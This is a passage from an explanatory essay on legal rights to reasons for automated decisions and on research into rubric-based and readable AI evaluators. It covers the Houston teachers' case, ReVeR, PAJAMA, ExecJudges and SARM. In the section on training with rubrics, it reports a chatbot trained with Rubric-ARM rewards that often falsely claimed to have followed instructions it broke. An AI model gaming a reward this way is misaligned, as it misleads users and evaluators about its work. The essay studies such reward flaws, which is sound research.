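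The attorney general's office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. It told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The state has since adopted the rules, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The final requirements for giving reasons may differ from those in the August draft. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who gets a poor explanation can complain but can't sue under it.

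### The Houston teachers' case

The US Constitution also forbids government employers from taking away a person's property without due process of law. A public school teacher's right to continue in a contracted job can count as property. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal court in Texas considered how this rule applies to secret scores.

The district rated teachers partly by a statistical system called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on test results by comparing their students' progress with other students' progress across the state. The district used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its equations and code as trade secrets. The district didn't check the scores, and it conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The teachers' expert had far more access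 to the system than any teacher would, but couldn't reproduce the scores either.

The court relied on earlier rulings that teachers facing dismissal must learn the reasons in enough detail to show any error. It compared the case with one about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the results checked because the laboratory had destroyed the samples. The court pointed out that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the teachers could not find out. Correcting one teacher's score was also difficult because it could change other teachers' scores across the district.

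The district argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to reproduce their scores to the last decimal place. The court allowed the due process claim to go to trial. It added that SAS could keep its formula secret, but that if a public body's use of a secret formula denies people due process, the remedy is to end that use. The parties settled later in 2017, so no court made a final ruling on the claim. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

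The teachers had also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. The court rejected that argument, holding that governments may use blunt tools as long as the tools have some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The teachers' claim about checking the scores survived. Defenders of a right to reasons want to draw the same distinction between accuracy and checking.

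### Which rules an opaque scorer could satisfy

The rules differ in what they demand and in who receives it:

| Rule | What the organisation must provide | Who receives it | Could an opaque but accurate scorer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Principal reasons for one decision | The applicant | Only if the lender can identify the reasons accurately |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The person, on request | Possibly, with tested statements about what would have changed the result |
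| AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions, known limits and means of oversight | The organisation using the system | Probably |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person, on request | Perhaps, depending on how courts read "main elements" |
| Colorado's statute | The decision, the system's role and, on request, the types of data | The person | Yes for the notice, but a human reviewer needs the principal factors |
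| Colorado's August draft | Also the principal reasons, inferences and scores | The person | Only if the organisation can identify the reasons accurately |
| Due process, as in Houston | Enough detail to find and challenge an error | The public employee | Perhaps, if the employee can verify the score |

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documents for regulators that describe the system's general logic and main design choices. A developer can write these for a neural network by describing its training data, structure and test results. The documents would help a regulator judge whether the developer had been careful, but they wouldn't show why the system rejected a particular applicant.

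None of these rules prohibits opaque models outright, so someone who puts accuracy first could keep the most accurate scorer and add a well-tested explanation method. This is most difficult under Regulation B, because the law requires the actual reasons and, as the example of the two orders shows, an opaque model may not have a unique set of them. A lender with a scorecard can derive its reasons by subtraction.

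The Houston case was about secrecy rather than opacity. If SAS had given the teachers' expert its data and code, the expert could have rerun the calculation and found a typing mistake, even if nobody could follow the formula. The same would be true of a neural network with millions of weights. Under the Court of Justice's standard, however, handing over the weights would explain nothing to the person concerned. A simple summary might satisfy the Court, but it would not have let the teachers verify their scores. A person needs both kinds of disclosure to check the calculation and understand what it was based on.

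### Correct reasons that don't help

Critics object that a notice can satisfy the law and still be useless. The applicant who scored 70 might receive a notice that lists credit limits, late payments and "age of automobile". Since the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, the applicant can't tell whether the car was too old or too new, and replacing it could lower the score.

The notice also doesn't show how much would have to change. Suppose the applicant raised their points on the first two reasons from the first method to the average for people who barely passed. That would add 12 points for credit use and 11 for the car, for a total of 93, and the lender would refuse the loan again even though the applicant had acted on accurate reasons. Some factors are also outside a person's control or, like late payments, change only with time.

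The CFPB's Circular 2023-03 argues that lenders' freedom not to explain why a factor matters makes it more important that they name the factor precisely. This is particularly so when the applicant would never have guessed it. A precise and accurate reason allows checks that a vague or false one would prevent. Someone who reads "age of automobile" may find that the lender has recorded a 2019 car as a 2009 one. Advocates who collect many notices can discover that a lender uses a factor and ask whether it should.

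This reply supports accurate reasons as a way to find errors and objectionable criteria, but it is weaker support for reasons as advice. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested is better advice, since "with no late payments, you would have passed" gives the applicant a target. But a lender can usually find several changes that would have reversed a decision, and may choose the least embarrassing one. The lender could mention the late payments and leave out the car, and the statement would still be true.

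## What happens to criteria when only accuracy is rewarded

The four positions would conflict much less if searching for accurate criteria always produced criteria that people would have chosen anyway. Researchers can test this by rewarding a rubric generator for accuracy alone and reading what it writes. Results so far differ between experiments, partly because they depend heavily on small details of the reward, such as how it treats ties between two answers.

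### How ties can favour a worse criterion

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of answers, knows which answer people preferred in each, and wants to compare two criteria:

| Criterion | Picks the preferred answer | Ties | Picks the other answer | Accuracy if ties count as errors | Accuracy if chance decides ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of factual error | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| Has more headings | 68 | 0 | 32 | 68% | 68% |

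The factual criterion often ties because both answers may be free of errors or both may contain one. When it separates the answers, it is right in 60 of 70 cases (86%). Counting headings is right in only 68% of cases, but it scores higher if ties count as errors.

The developer could also combine the two criteria, checking the facts first and counting headings only to break ties. If headings are as reliable in the tied pairs as elsewhere, the combination gets about 80 pairs right. But where ties count as errors, even breaking them with a coin toss would raise the factual criterion's score from 60 to about 75. A rubric generator trained under that rule is therefore rewarded for adding almost any criterion that separates the answers, even one that has little to do with quality.

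### A rubric generator trained for accuracy

Liu and Wang ran the most direct test in October 2026 with their system, ReVeR. Its rubric generator and its judge are both small language models, and the judge scores each answer separately. A criterion is either a hard rule, which an answer meets or fails, or a principle, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The total is

score = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

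The second term is always less than 1, so principles only break ties between answers that meet the same number of hard rules. In one test case, a user wanted a college recommendation that used the letter p at least 15 times. The better answer met three of the four hard rules and scored 10 on the only principle, for a total of 3 + 10/101, or 3.10. The other answer met two hard rules and scored 0 on the principle, for a total of 2.

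Training had two stages. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first wrote rubrics and judged answers for 41,388 pairs without knowing which answer people had preferred. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 pairs for which its scores agreed with people's choices, and trained the two small models to imitate its work. They then froze the judge and trained the generator further by reinforcement learning on 7,118 examples, with this reward:

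reward = 1 if the rubric and judgments are valid and s(preferred) > s(rejected), and 0 otherwise

A tie earns nothing, and the formula contains no term for what an expert would have written.

To measure rubric fidelity, Liu and Wang used RubricBench, a test set that includes rubrics written by experts. A language model decided whether each generated criterion meant the same as an expert's. Precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion, recall is the share of expert criteria that a generated one matches, and F1 combines the two. The table compares the generator before and after it was rewarded for accuracy:

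| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference accuracy on 11 test sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| F1 against expert rubrics, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 against expert rubrics, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1% | 1.4% |

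Many of the expert criteria that dropped out were plain requirements of the request, such as writing entirely in Spanish or using a limerick's five-line form. The new criteria more often described general qualities. On chat requests, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%.

Liu and Wang attribute the shift to ties. Two answers often meet the same number of hard rules, but they rarely get exactly the same score on a scale of 0 to 100, so a rubric with more principles ties less often. Their figures for instruction following show what this did to accuracy:

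| What decided the pair | Share of pairs, before | Accuracy, before | Share of pairs, after | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 60.4% | 75.8% | 54.5% | 77.1% |
| Principles | 35.0% | 43.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |

Weighting each accuracy by its share gives an overall accuracy of 61.0% before training and 62.1% after. The principles were right less than half the time, but a wrong guess lowers accuracy no more than a tie does. Training removed ties from 2.7% of the pairs, and deciding those pairs by coin toss would have added about 1.4 points, slightly more than the actual gain. If coin tosses had decided all ties, accuracy would have fallen from 63.1% to 62.8% on instruction following and from 54.5% to 52.8% on chat. On these requests, the generator moved away from the experts' criteria without getting better at identifying the preferred answer.

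Principles did better across the full set of benchmarks, where they favoured the preferred answer in 58% to 59% of the pairs that tied on hard rules. The one-point rise in average accuracy may therefore be partly real, but it shrinks to 0.3 points when the judge scores each answer five times and compares the averages, which makes exact ties rarer. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so another run might have given a different result.

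The fall in fidelity is larger, but it depends on the matcher. For the request "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted the original generator's criterion about being organised and easy to follow, but rejected the retrained generator's criterion about being clear and organised enough for a reader without special knowledge. Many people would call both equally close. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that a similar F1 measure could be about 0.5 or as low as 0.1, depending on the definition of a match they gave the matching model. Comparing the scores before and after training is more informative than either score alone because the matcher was the same. The loss of requirements like writing in Spanish is also hard to explain by differences in wording.

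Lower fidelity seems to matter more on some tasks than others. On instruction following, the retrained system chose correctly in 37% of pairs when its rubric matched none of the experts' criteria and in 72% when it matched three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many it matched. This makes sense if an explicit requirement often determines which answer is better, while preferences in ordinary conversation depend on more things than a short list can cover.

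The generator did not have to abandon the experts' criteria to be accurate. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge got 83.1% of RubricBench's pairs right with the expert rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. A generator that found the most accurate criteria for these pairs would probably have moved closer to the experts' criteria. Liu and Wang's training instead produced a small, easy gain from breaking ties.

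### Models trained with the rubrics

Liu and Wang also used the evaluators to train a chatbot model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared ReVeR with two rival systems that write rubrics. Rubric-ARM was the more accurate of those two. The next table gives the results of reinforcement learning. IFEval and MulDimIF test whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, and the last column shows how many of the 541 answers ended by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions.

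| Source of rewards | Preference accuracy | IFEval, strict | MulDimIF | Claims of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 72.1% | 51.7% | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 63.9% | 75.0% | 51.3% | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3% | 63.4% | 39.3% | 56 |
| ReVeR before accuracy training | 68.1% | 76.0% | 58.7% | 2 |
| ReVeR after accuracy training | 69.1% | 76.0% | 55.6% | 2 |

The model trained with Rubric-ARM claimed to have followed instructions far more often than the original model did, but it followed them less. It broke 63% of the rules about capital letters in MulDimIF, compared with 4% for the original model. The claims may have caused some of these failures, since a closing line like "This answer is entirely in lower case" breaks the rule it describes. When the IFEval checker also accepted answers that passed without their first line, last line or bold type, the model's score rose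 by 12 points. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared once the benchmark corrected for style.

Rubric-ARM's judge, rather than its criteria, may be at fault. For the college request, Rubric-ARM wrote the same rule about the letter p as ReVeR did. ReVeR's judge ran a program and counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the answers, and in every trial it chose the one with 13. A judge that can't count may also accept an answer's statement that it meets a word limit. The two systems differ in both criteria and judges, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

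Preference accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward will work in training. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoLM* that a conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, while their own rubric system scored 46.0%. But the model they trained with the rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve tests of ability, against 59.7% for the one trained with the reward model.

### Training that makes criteria more specific

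Li and colleagues' rubrics also changed in the opposite direction from ReVeR's. They trained a single model both to answer requests and to write rubrics for judging the answers. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, applied the rubrics. The reward for a rubric was

reward = 0.7 × (s(better) − s(worse)) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, 0 if not)

No person judged which answer in a pair was better. In many pairs, the answer from a later stage of training counted as the better one, on the assumption that the model had improved.

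With training, the share of criteria that were bare labels, such as a single word naming a quality, fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that stated a constraint rose from 7.7% to 20.3%. For a problem about the largest area with a perimeter of 48, the trained generator put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gave 144. The judge then only had to look for that number, which a small model can do more reliably than it can check a proof. But if the generator gets the number wrong, the criterion will penalise every correct answer.

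The different rewards may explain why the two experiments disagree. ReVeR's generator received the full reward if the preferred answer won by any margin, so a principle that led to scores of 61 and 60 was enough. Li and colleagues' reward grows with the margin, which favours criteria that one answer clearly meets and the other clearly fails. They also used a weaker judge, which probably needed more explicit instructions, and a generator that started from vaguer rubrics. Neither experiment varied these factors separately.

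Sun and colleagues also got specific criteria from preference data, by concentrating on difficult pairs. They had a language model propose criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, and collected these in a shared bank. A small network learned which criteria to use for each request. The comparison of answers A and B is a weighted sum:

F(A, B) = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here αᵢ is how relevant criterion i is to the request, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison of A and B on that criterion. If A meets the criterion and B fails it, zᵢ can be as high as 1.25. If both meet it but A does so better, zᵢ is 0.25. A strict requirement can therefore distinguish between two answers that both satisfy it, so replacing it with a vague one gains less.

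After each of the first two training rounds, Sun and colleagues looked for pairs that the system got wrong or only narrowly right. They had a language model write plausible but worse answers to the same requests, then propose new criteria that would expose the faults. With the resulting rubrics, the judge got 82.8% of RubricBench's pairs right, almost as many as with the expert rubrics. The gap was larger on safety, where it got 83.8% right, against 92.5% with the expert rubrics. These results show that training on preferences can produce readable criteria that are nearly as accurate as the experts', though not necessarily the same ones.

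Developers can also reward fidelity directly. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on medical questions with four equally weighted rewards. These were for separating good answers from bad, covering different qualities, helping a model improve its answers, and similarity to reference rubrics. They included the similarity reward to stop the generator drifting toward idiosyncratic criteria.

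Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the reference rubrics. Its overall accuracy on RubricBench was only about a point lower (51.0% against 51.9%), but accuracy on safety rose from 35.0% to 53.8%, and accuracy on instruction following fell from 59.7% to 45.2%. They think the generator drifted toward the safety concerns that are common in medical data. The answering model trained alongside it earned 41.7% of the available points on a medical benchmark it had not seen in training, down from 60.5%. They ran each experiment once, and removing the reference rubrics also changed the reward for improving answers, so the loss of the similarity reward may not account for the whole difference.

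### Whether other judges can use the criteria

A generator that trains with one judge could learn criteria that work only because of that judge's quirks. For instance, if the judge gives higher scores whenever a rubric mentions evidence, the generator may mention evidence everywhere. Giving the rubrics to a different judge is one way to find out. Li and colleagues did this with three judges that their generator had not trained with:

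| Judge | RewardBench 2, untrained rubrics | RewardBench 2, trained rubrics | JudgeBench, untrained rubrics | JudgeBench, trained rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2% | 46.0% | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% | 49.3% | 63.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5% | 43.9% | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% | 22.2% | 35.8% |

The trained rubrics helped in most cases, so they don't depend entirely on one judge's quirks. But the largest gains went to a bigger model from the same family as the training judge, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse on RewardBench 2. Many JudgeBench pairs probably tied, since the scores were well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties, as it did with ReVeR.

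Training with several judges might make rubrics more portable. Li and colleagues tried three versions of this with five small judges. With OLMo-3-7B, the version that rewarded correct votes and agreement among the judges raised JudgeBench accuracy from 40.2% to 46.2%. The other two lowered it to 38.0% and 31.1%. *Rationale Matters* (2026) also builds the transfer test into training, but with a separate model that learns only to follow rubrics. It treats that model's accuracy as a measure of whether a rubric contains enough information for another model to use.

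Rubrics for predicting people's preferences between images can also transfer from one model to another. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices 75.9% of the time without a rubric. This rose to 77.5% with rubrics from a much smaller model, 78.3% with rubrics from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own. Even the smaller model's rubrics therefore produced about half the improvement that Gemini's own did.

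Skalnes and colleagues propose a harder test, which measures whether improving an answer by one rubric also improves it by an expert's. They took answers to 105 health questions and had a language model edit each one to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. A different model then scored the edited answers against expert rubrics. Of the three models that wrote rubrics, only Opus-5's rubrics produced a statistically significant gain, and the edited answers met just 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. Edits designed to fail the generated rubrics had a much larger effect, making answers fail 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met.

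On this evidence, generated rubrics are better at detecting bad answers than at showing how to improve decent ones. These generators weren't trained for accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether such training helps or hurts. Running the same test on ReVeR's rubrics before and after accuracy training could help answer that, without depending on a matcher's assessment of their wording.

### Criteria that people would not write

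All the criteria in these experiments were still in plain English, even ReVeR's, which became less faithful to the task. The generators are language models that have learned to write ordinary text, the judges have to understand the criteria, and both ReVeR and Li and colleagues' system were trained with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Some mistakes in criteria are easy to spot when the criteria are written in plain English. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, but the user had not mentioned an annual amount. A vague principle such as "the response is accurate and practical" is harder to object to.

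A reward model can score text without putting its criteria into words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for unstated criteria in ten reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, fragments and symbols that language models build text from, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

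One model's highest-scoring words included "love", "wonder" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. It scored ".assertFalse", a fragment of computer code, lowest and "homosexuals" second lowest. Christian and colleagues suggest that mentions of minority groups often appear in the unsafe or rejected answers in training data. If so, the models learned a pattern that predicted people's choices in that data but that few developers would knowingly put in a rubric.

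The models also tended to give common words higher scores. Positive words are more common than negative ones, but even allowing for this, the effect remained statistically significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on whether the question was about the best, greatest or worst thing.

Not every odd-looking score is a fault, since a code fragment is a bad answer to the question. Reward models also normally score whole answers. To study longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The highest-scoring answer it found to "What is the best thing ever?" was an ungrammatical string about love that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The reward model evidently responds to features that text can have even when it makes no sense.

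Earlier research found something similar in image classifiers. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with the mistaken labels. It still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

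In 2022, Mingkai Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for short prompts that would improve a language model's performance on tasks such as classifying reviews. Many of the best prompts were ungrammatical gibberish, and they often worked on other language models too. A rubric that works across language models could therefore still be meaningless to people, so developers who want readable criteria also have to test them on human readers.

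## How much accuracy readable criteria cost

Researchers can estimate what readable criteria cost by comparing two evaluators:

price of readability = accuracy of the opaque evaluator − accuracy of the readable one

The accuracy an evaluator loses by using readable criteria is separate from the legibility tax, which affects the system being evaluated. Subtracting the readable evaluator's accuracy from the opaque one's isolates the effect of readability only if the two are otherwise alike. The loss will look too small if the opaque evaluator is weak or out of date, and too large if it learned from far more data.

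So far, the loss in accuracy has depended mostly on which part of the evaluator is made readable. Giving a language-model judge a written rubric usually doesn't reduce its accuracy and often improves it. Replacing the judge with program code lowers accuracy by about 8 points compared with a strong judge of general text, but by little or nothing on some search tasks. Breaking a grade into small criteria and adding up the results does no harm in some tests but greatly reduces accuracy in others.

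### Rubrics learned from 70 pairs

Xie and colleagues' method involves no training. A language model proposes criteria to explain a human choice between two answers, and a judge applies them to the same pair. If the judge picks the answer the human rejected, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.

The resulting pool contains many criteria that mean nearly the same thing. To thin it out, a program converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for a varied set. It measures variety by a quantity called the coding rate:

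C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here E holds the embeddings as columns, n is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant (det) grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding a second criterion with the same meaning leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. The program keeps adding whichever criterion raises C the most.

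Xie and colleagues fed in pairs ten at a time and stopped after 70, when new criteria no longer added variety. This left about 60 criteria, which they arranged under five headings. The table compares judges that used this rubric with judges that didn't, and with two reward models from the Skywork-V2 family:

| Evaluator | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4% | 81.8% |
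| Qwen3-8B, hand-written instructions from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubric | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no rubric | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, learned rubric | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the same judge with and without the rubric. On average, both judges scored higher with it. The smaller judge gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2 and the larger one only 0.2, perhaps because a strong judge already applies most of these criteria unprompted. Much of the smaller judge's gain didn't require learning from preferences, since the hand-written instructions raised its score by 4.6 points. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, the hand-written instructions scored 78.6% and the learned rubric 75.7%.

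Xie and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B with their rubric beat the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 26 million pairs. But the Skywork model built on Llama did better on average than any judge with a rubric, so readable criteria seem to raise or lower accuracy depending on which reward model is the baseline. Comparing 70 pairs with 26 million is also misleading, because the judge scored 74.4% without any of the 70 pairs. It had already learned most of what it needed from its own, much larger, training data.

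Comparing these judges with reward models is also difficult because Xie and colleagues' procedure seems to be easier for language-model judges than RewardBench 2's official one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the official leaderboard, on which Claude Sonnet 4 scores 71.2%, 15.5 points lower than its score without a rubric in Xie and colleagues' tests. The reward model ArmoRM, however, scores 66.5% in both papers. Xie and colleagues' judges may score higher because they choose between two answers instead of four. The easier procedure could account for all of the small judge's 2.7-point lead over the Skywork model, but it doesn't affect the comparison between a judge with the rubric and the same judge without it.

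The rubric also worked well as a source of training data. Xie and colleagues had their judge pick the better of two answers to each of many requests, then trained the chatbot model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its choices. On Arena-Hard, the trained model had a win rate of 54.2%, compared with 55.1% for a version trained with Skywork rewards. After a style correction that removes the advantage of longer and more heavily formatted answers, the model trained on the judge's choices scored 57.0% and the Skywork version 50.3%. However, the Skywork result comes from another research group, so the training may have differed in other ways.

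Only the list of criteria became readable in these experiments. A language model still applied it, and nobody could read how.

### Programs in place of a judge

Code removes that limitation but loses more accuracy. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced PAJAMA, the first version of the system of Python judges described earlier. GPT-4o wrote 52 programs for about five cents. Some measured plain features such as sentence count, headings and words like "therefore". Others could call small neural networks to check facts or detect hate speech, so even this code was not fully readable.

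Each program voted on which answer was better, and a statistical model weighted the votes by how reliable each program seemed. Accuracy depended on having many programs. On the Prometheus dataset, the combined vote of three programs matched the recorded preference about 59% of the time, while the combined vote of all 52 matched it 82.2% of the time. An auditor who wanted the more accurate evaluator therefore had to read 52 programs instead of three.

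The researchers then trained one small reward model on the programs' verdicts and another on verdicts from GPT models. On held-out pairs from the same datasets, the model trained on program verdicts was right in 72.8% of cases on one dataset and 63.3% on another, compared with 82.9% and 74.5% for the model trained on GPT verdicts. Its accuracy was therefore about 10 and 11 points lower, though the researchers call its results competitive.

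Huang and colleagues' 2026 version did better with fewer programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that did well on 500 labelled pairs. On Prometheus, eight programs reached 88.8%. The average across five datasets was 78.1%, which is 7.6 points below GPT-5 but about equal to OLMo-2-13B, a language model that judges 47 times more slowly. A developer who would otherwise use a small, cheap judge may therefore lose no accuracy by switching to code.

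Combining programs with a language model reduces the loss of accuracy further. When the programs sent their least certain cases to a small model called OLMo-3-7B, accuracy rose to 82.2%, 3.5 points below GPT-5. With most of the small models tested, the combination was most accurate when the language model handled 32% to 42% of cases. Readable code still decided most cases at those shares, but an auditor would most want to see the reasons for the hard ones, which the opaque model decided.

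Huang and colleagues also report that, as training data for reward models, program verdicts now beat GPT-4's. This result depends heavily on the baseline. Both papers trained reward models on Prometheus data and tested them on RewardBench, an older benchmark of answer pairs on which guessing gets 50%:

| RewardBench category | 2025: GPT-4 verdicts | 2025: program verdicts | 2026: GPT-4 verdicts | 2026: program verdicts |
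|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9% | 75.0% | 68.4% | 79.3% |
| Chat Hard | 38.4% | 40.6% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning | 82.3% | 59.5% | 55.7% | 60.6% |

In Chat and Reasoning, the reward models trained on program verdicts did only slightly better in 2026 than in 2025. Program verdicts came out ahead in 2026 mainly because the model trained on GPT-4's verdicts did much worse than its 2025 counterpart. The 2026 experiment used a different base model and 20,000 pairs instead of about 60,000, and either change could have caused the drop. In Chat Hard, which pairs good answers with subtly worse ones, all four models did worse than guessing. A reward model trained on program verdicts is an ordinary neural network, so reading the programs' code shows where its training data came from but not how it scores an answer.

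### Programs that grade search results

Code is better suited to judging search results, because a person deciding whether a document is relevant often looks for particular names, dates or terms. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for each search topic. For a topic asking when the Salvation Army was founded, the programs check whether a document mentions the organisation, whether it gives a founding date and whether it is mainly about that question. A fixed formula turns each program's results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the system, ExecJudges, averages the three grades and rounds down.

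The researchers compared these grades with those of trained assessors from NIST, the US standards agency, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The opaque baseline was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages at a time. The researchers also gave both evaluators 16 passages per topic that NIST had already graded:

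| Collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 graded examples | Sonnet 5.5, 16 graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
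| News articles (Robust04) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Research papers (TREC-COVID) | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

Without graded examples, the programs matched Sonnet on one of the four collections kept for testing and did worse on the other three. The match was on the 2022 collection, and it did not hold when Sonnet graded one passage at a time. Sonnet then agreed with NIST significantly better than the programs did, by 0.577 to 0.513. The programs also matched Sonnet on the first three collections, but the researchers had developed the method on the first two and piloted it on the third.

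The programs did worst on long documents with detailed descriptions of what counts as relevant. They also failed when a passage expressed the right idea in different words. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explained that heat and cold "travel across that bridge". The NIST assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2, but all three programs gave it a 0.

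Graded examples helped the programs more than they helped Sonnet on most collections, and with them the programs beat Sonnet on four of the seven. A program's writer draws a rule from the examples, and the program applies it to every passage in the same way. However, the researchers chose examples to represent every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they instead used the top three passages from a standard keyword search, agreement hardly changed.

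The baseline also makes the programs look better because the model that wrote them is more powerful than the judge. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs, alpha fell to between 0.34 and 0.49 on the first three collections.

These differences may matter little to someone who only wants to know which search engine is best. When the engines were ranked by the programs' grades and by NIST's, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was between 0.87 and 0.91. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.87 means that the two rankings put 93.5% of pairs of engines in the same order. Agreement was lower among the ten best engines for every automatic method, including these programs.

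The researchers did not test whether people can follow the programs. Each is about 70 lines long, but there are three for every topic, so the 2022 collection alone has more than 200 programs and roughly 16,000 lines. A single program for all topics would be far easier to audit, but it had almost no accuracy when tested, with an alpha between −0.09 and 0.12. The method is accurate because it uses many narrow criteria, which also make the whole evaluator slow to read.

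### Readable features inside a reward model

Another approach keeps the neural network and makes one layer of it readable. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, SARM, does this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to represent a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea.

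Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on the internal state halfway up a Llama-3 model. They then discarded the upper half of the model, froze the part of the autoencoder that detects features, and trained the lower half on 80,000 preference pairs, along with one weight per feature. The score is

score = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. In the largest version there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any one answer. For example, a feature labelled "Calculations and programming" has a weight of about +0.0008, and one labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of about −0.0009. If an answer activated the first with a strength of 50 and the second with a strength of 200, they would add 0.04 to the score and subtract 0.18.

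This version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. The best other model that Zhang and colleagues list has 27 billion parameters and scored 72.5%. An ordinary reward model from the creators of the 80,000 pairs scored 71.8%. In this comparison, readable features did not reduce accuracy. But SARM is well behind the two Skywork-V2 models in Xie and colleagues' results, which scored 78.2% and 86.5%. Readability doesn't explain all of that gap, because the Skywork-V2 models learned from hundreds of times as much preference data.

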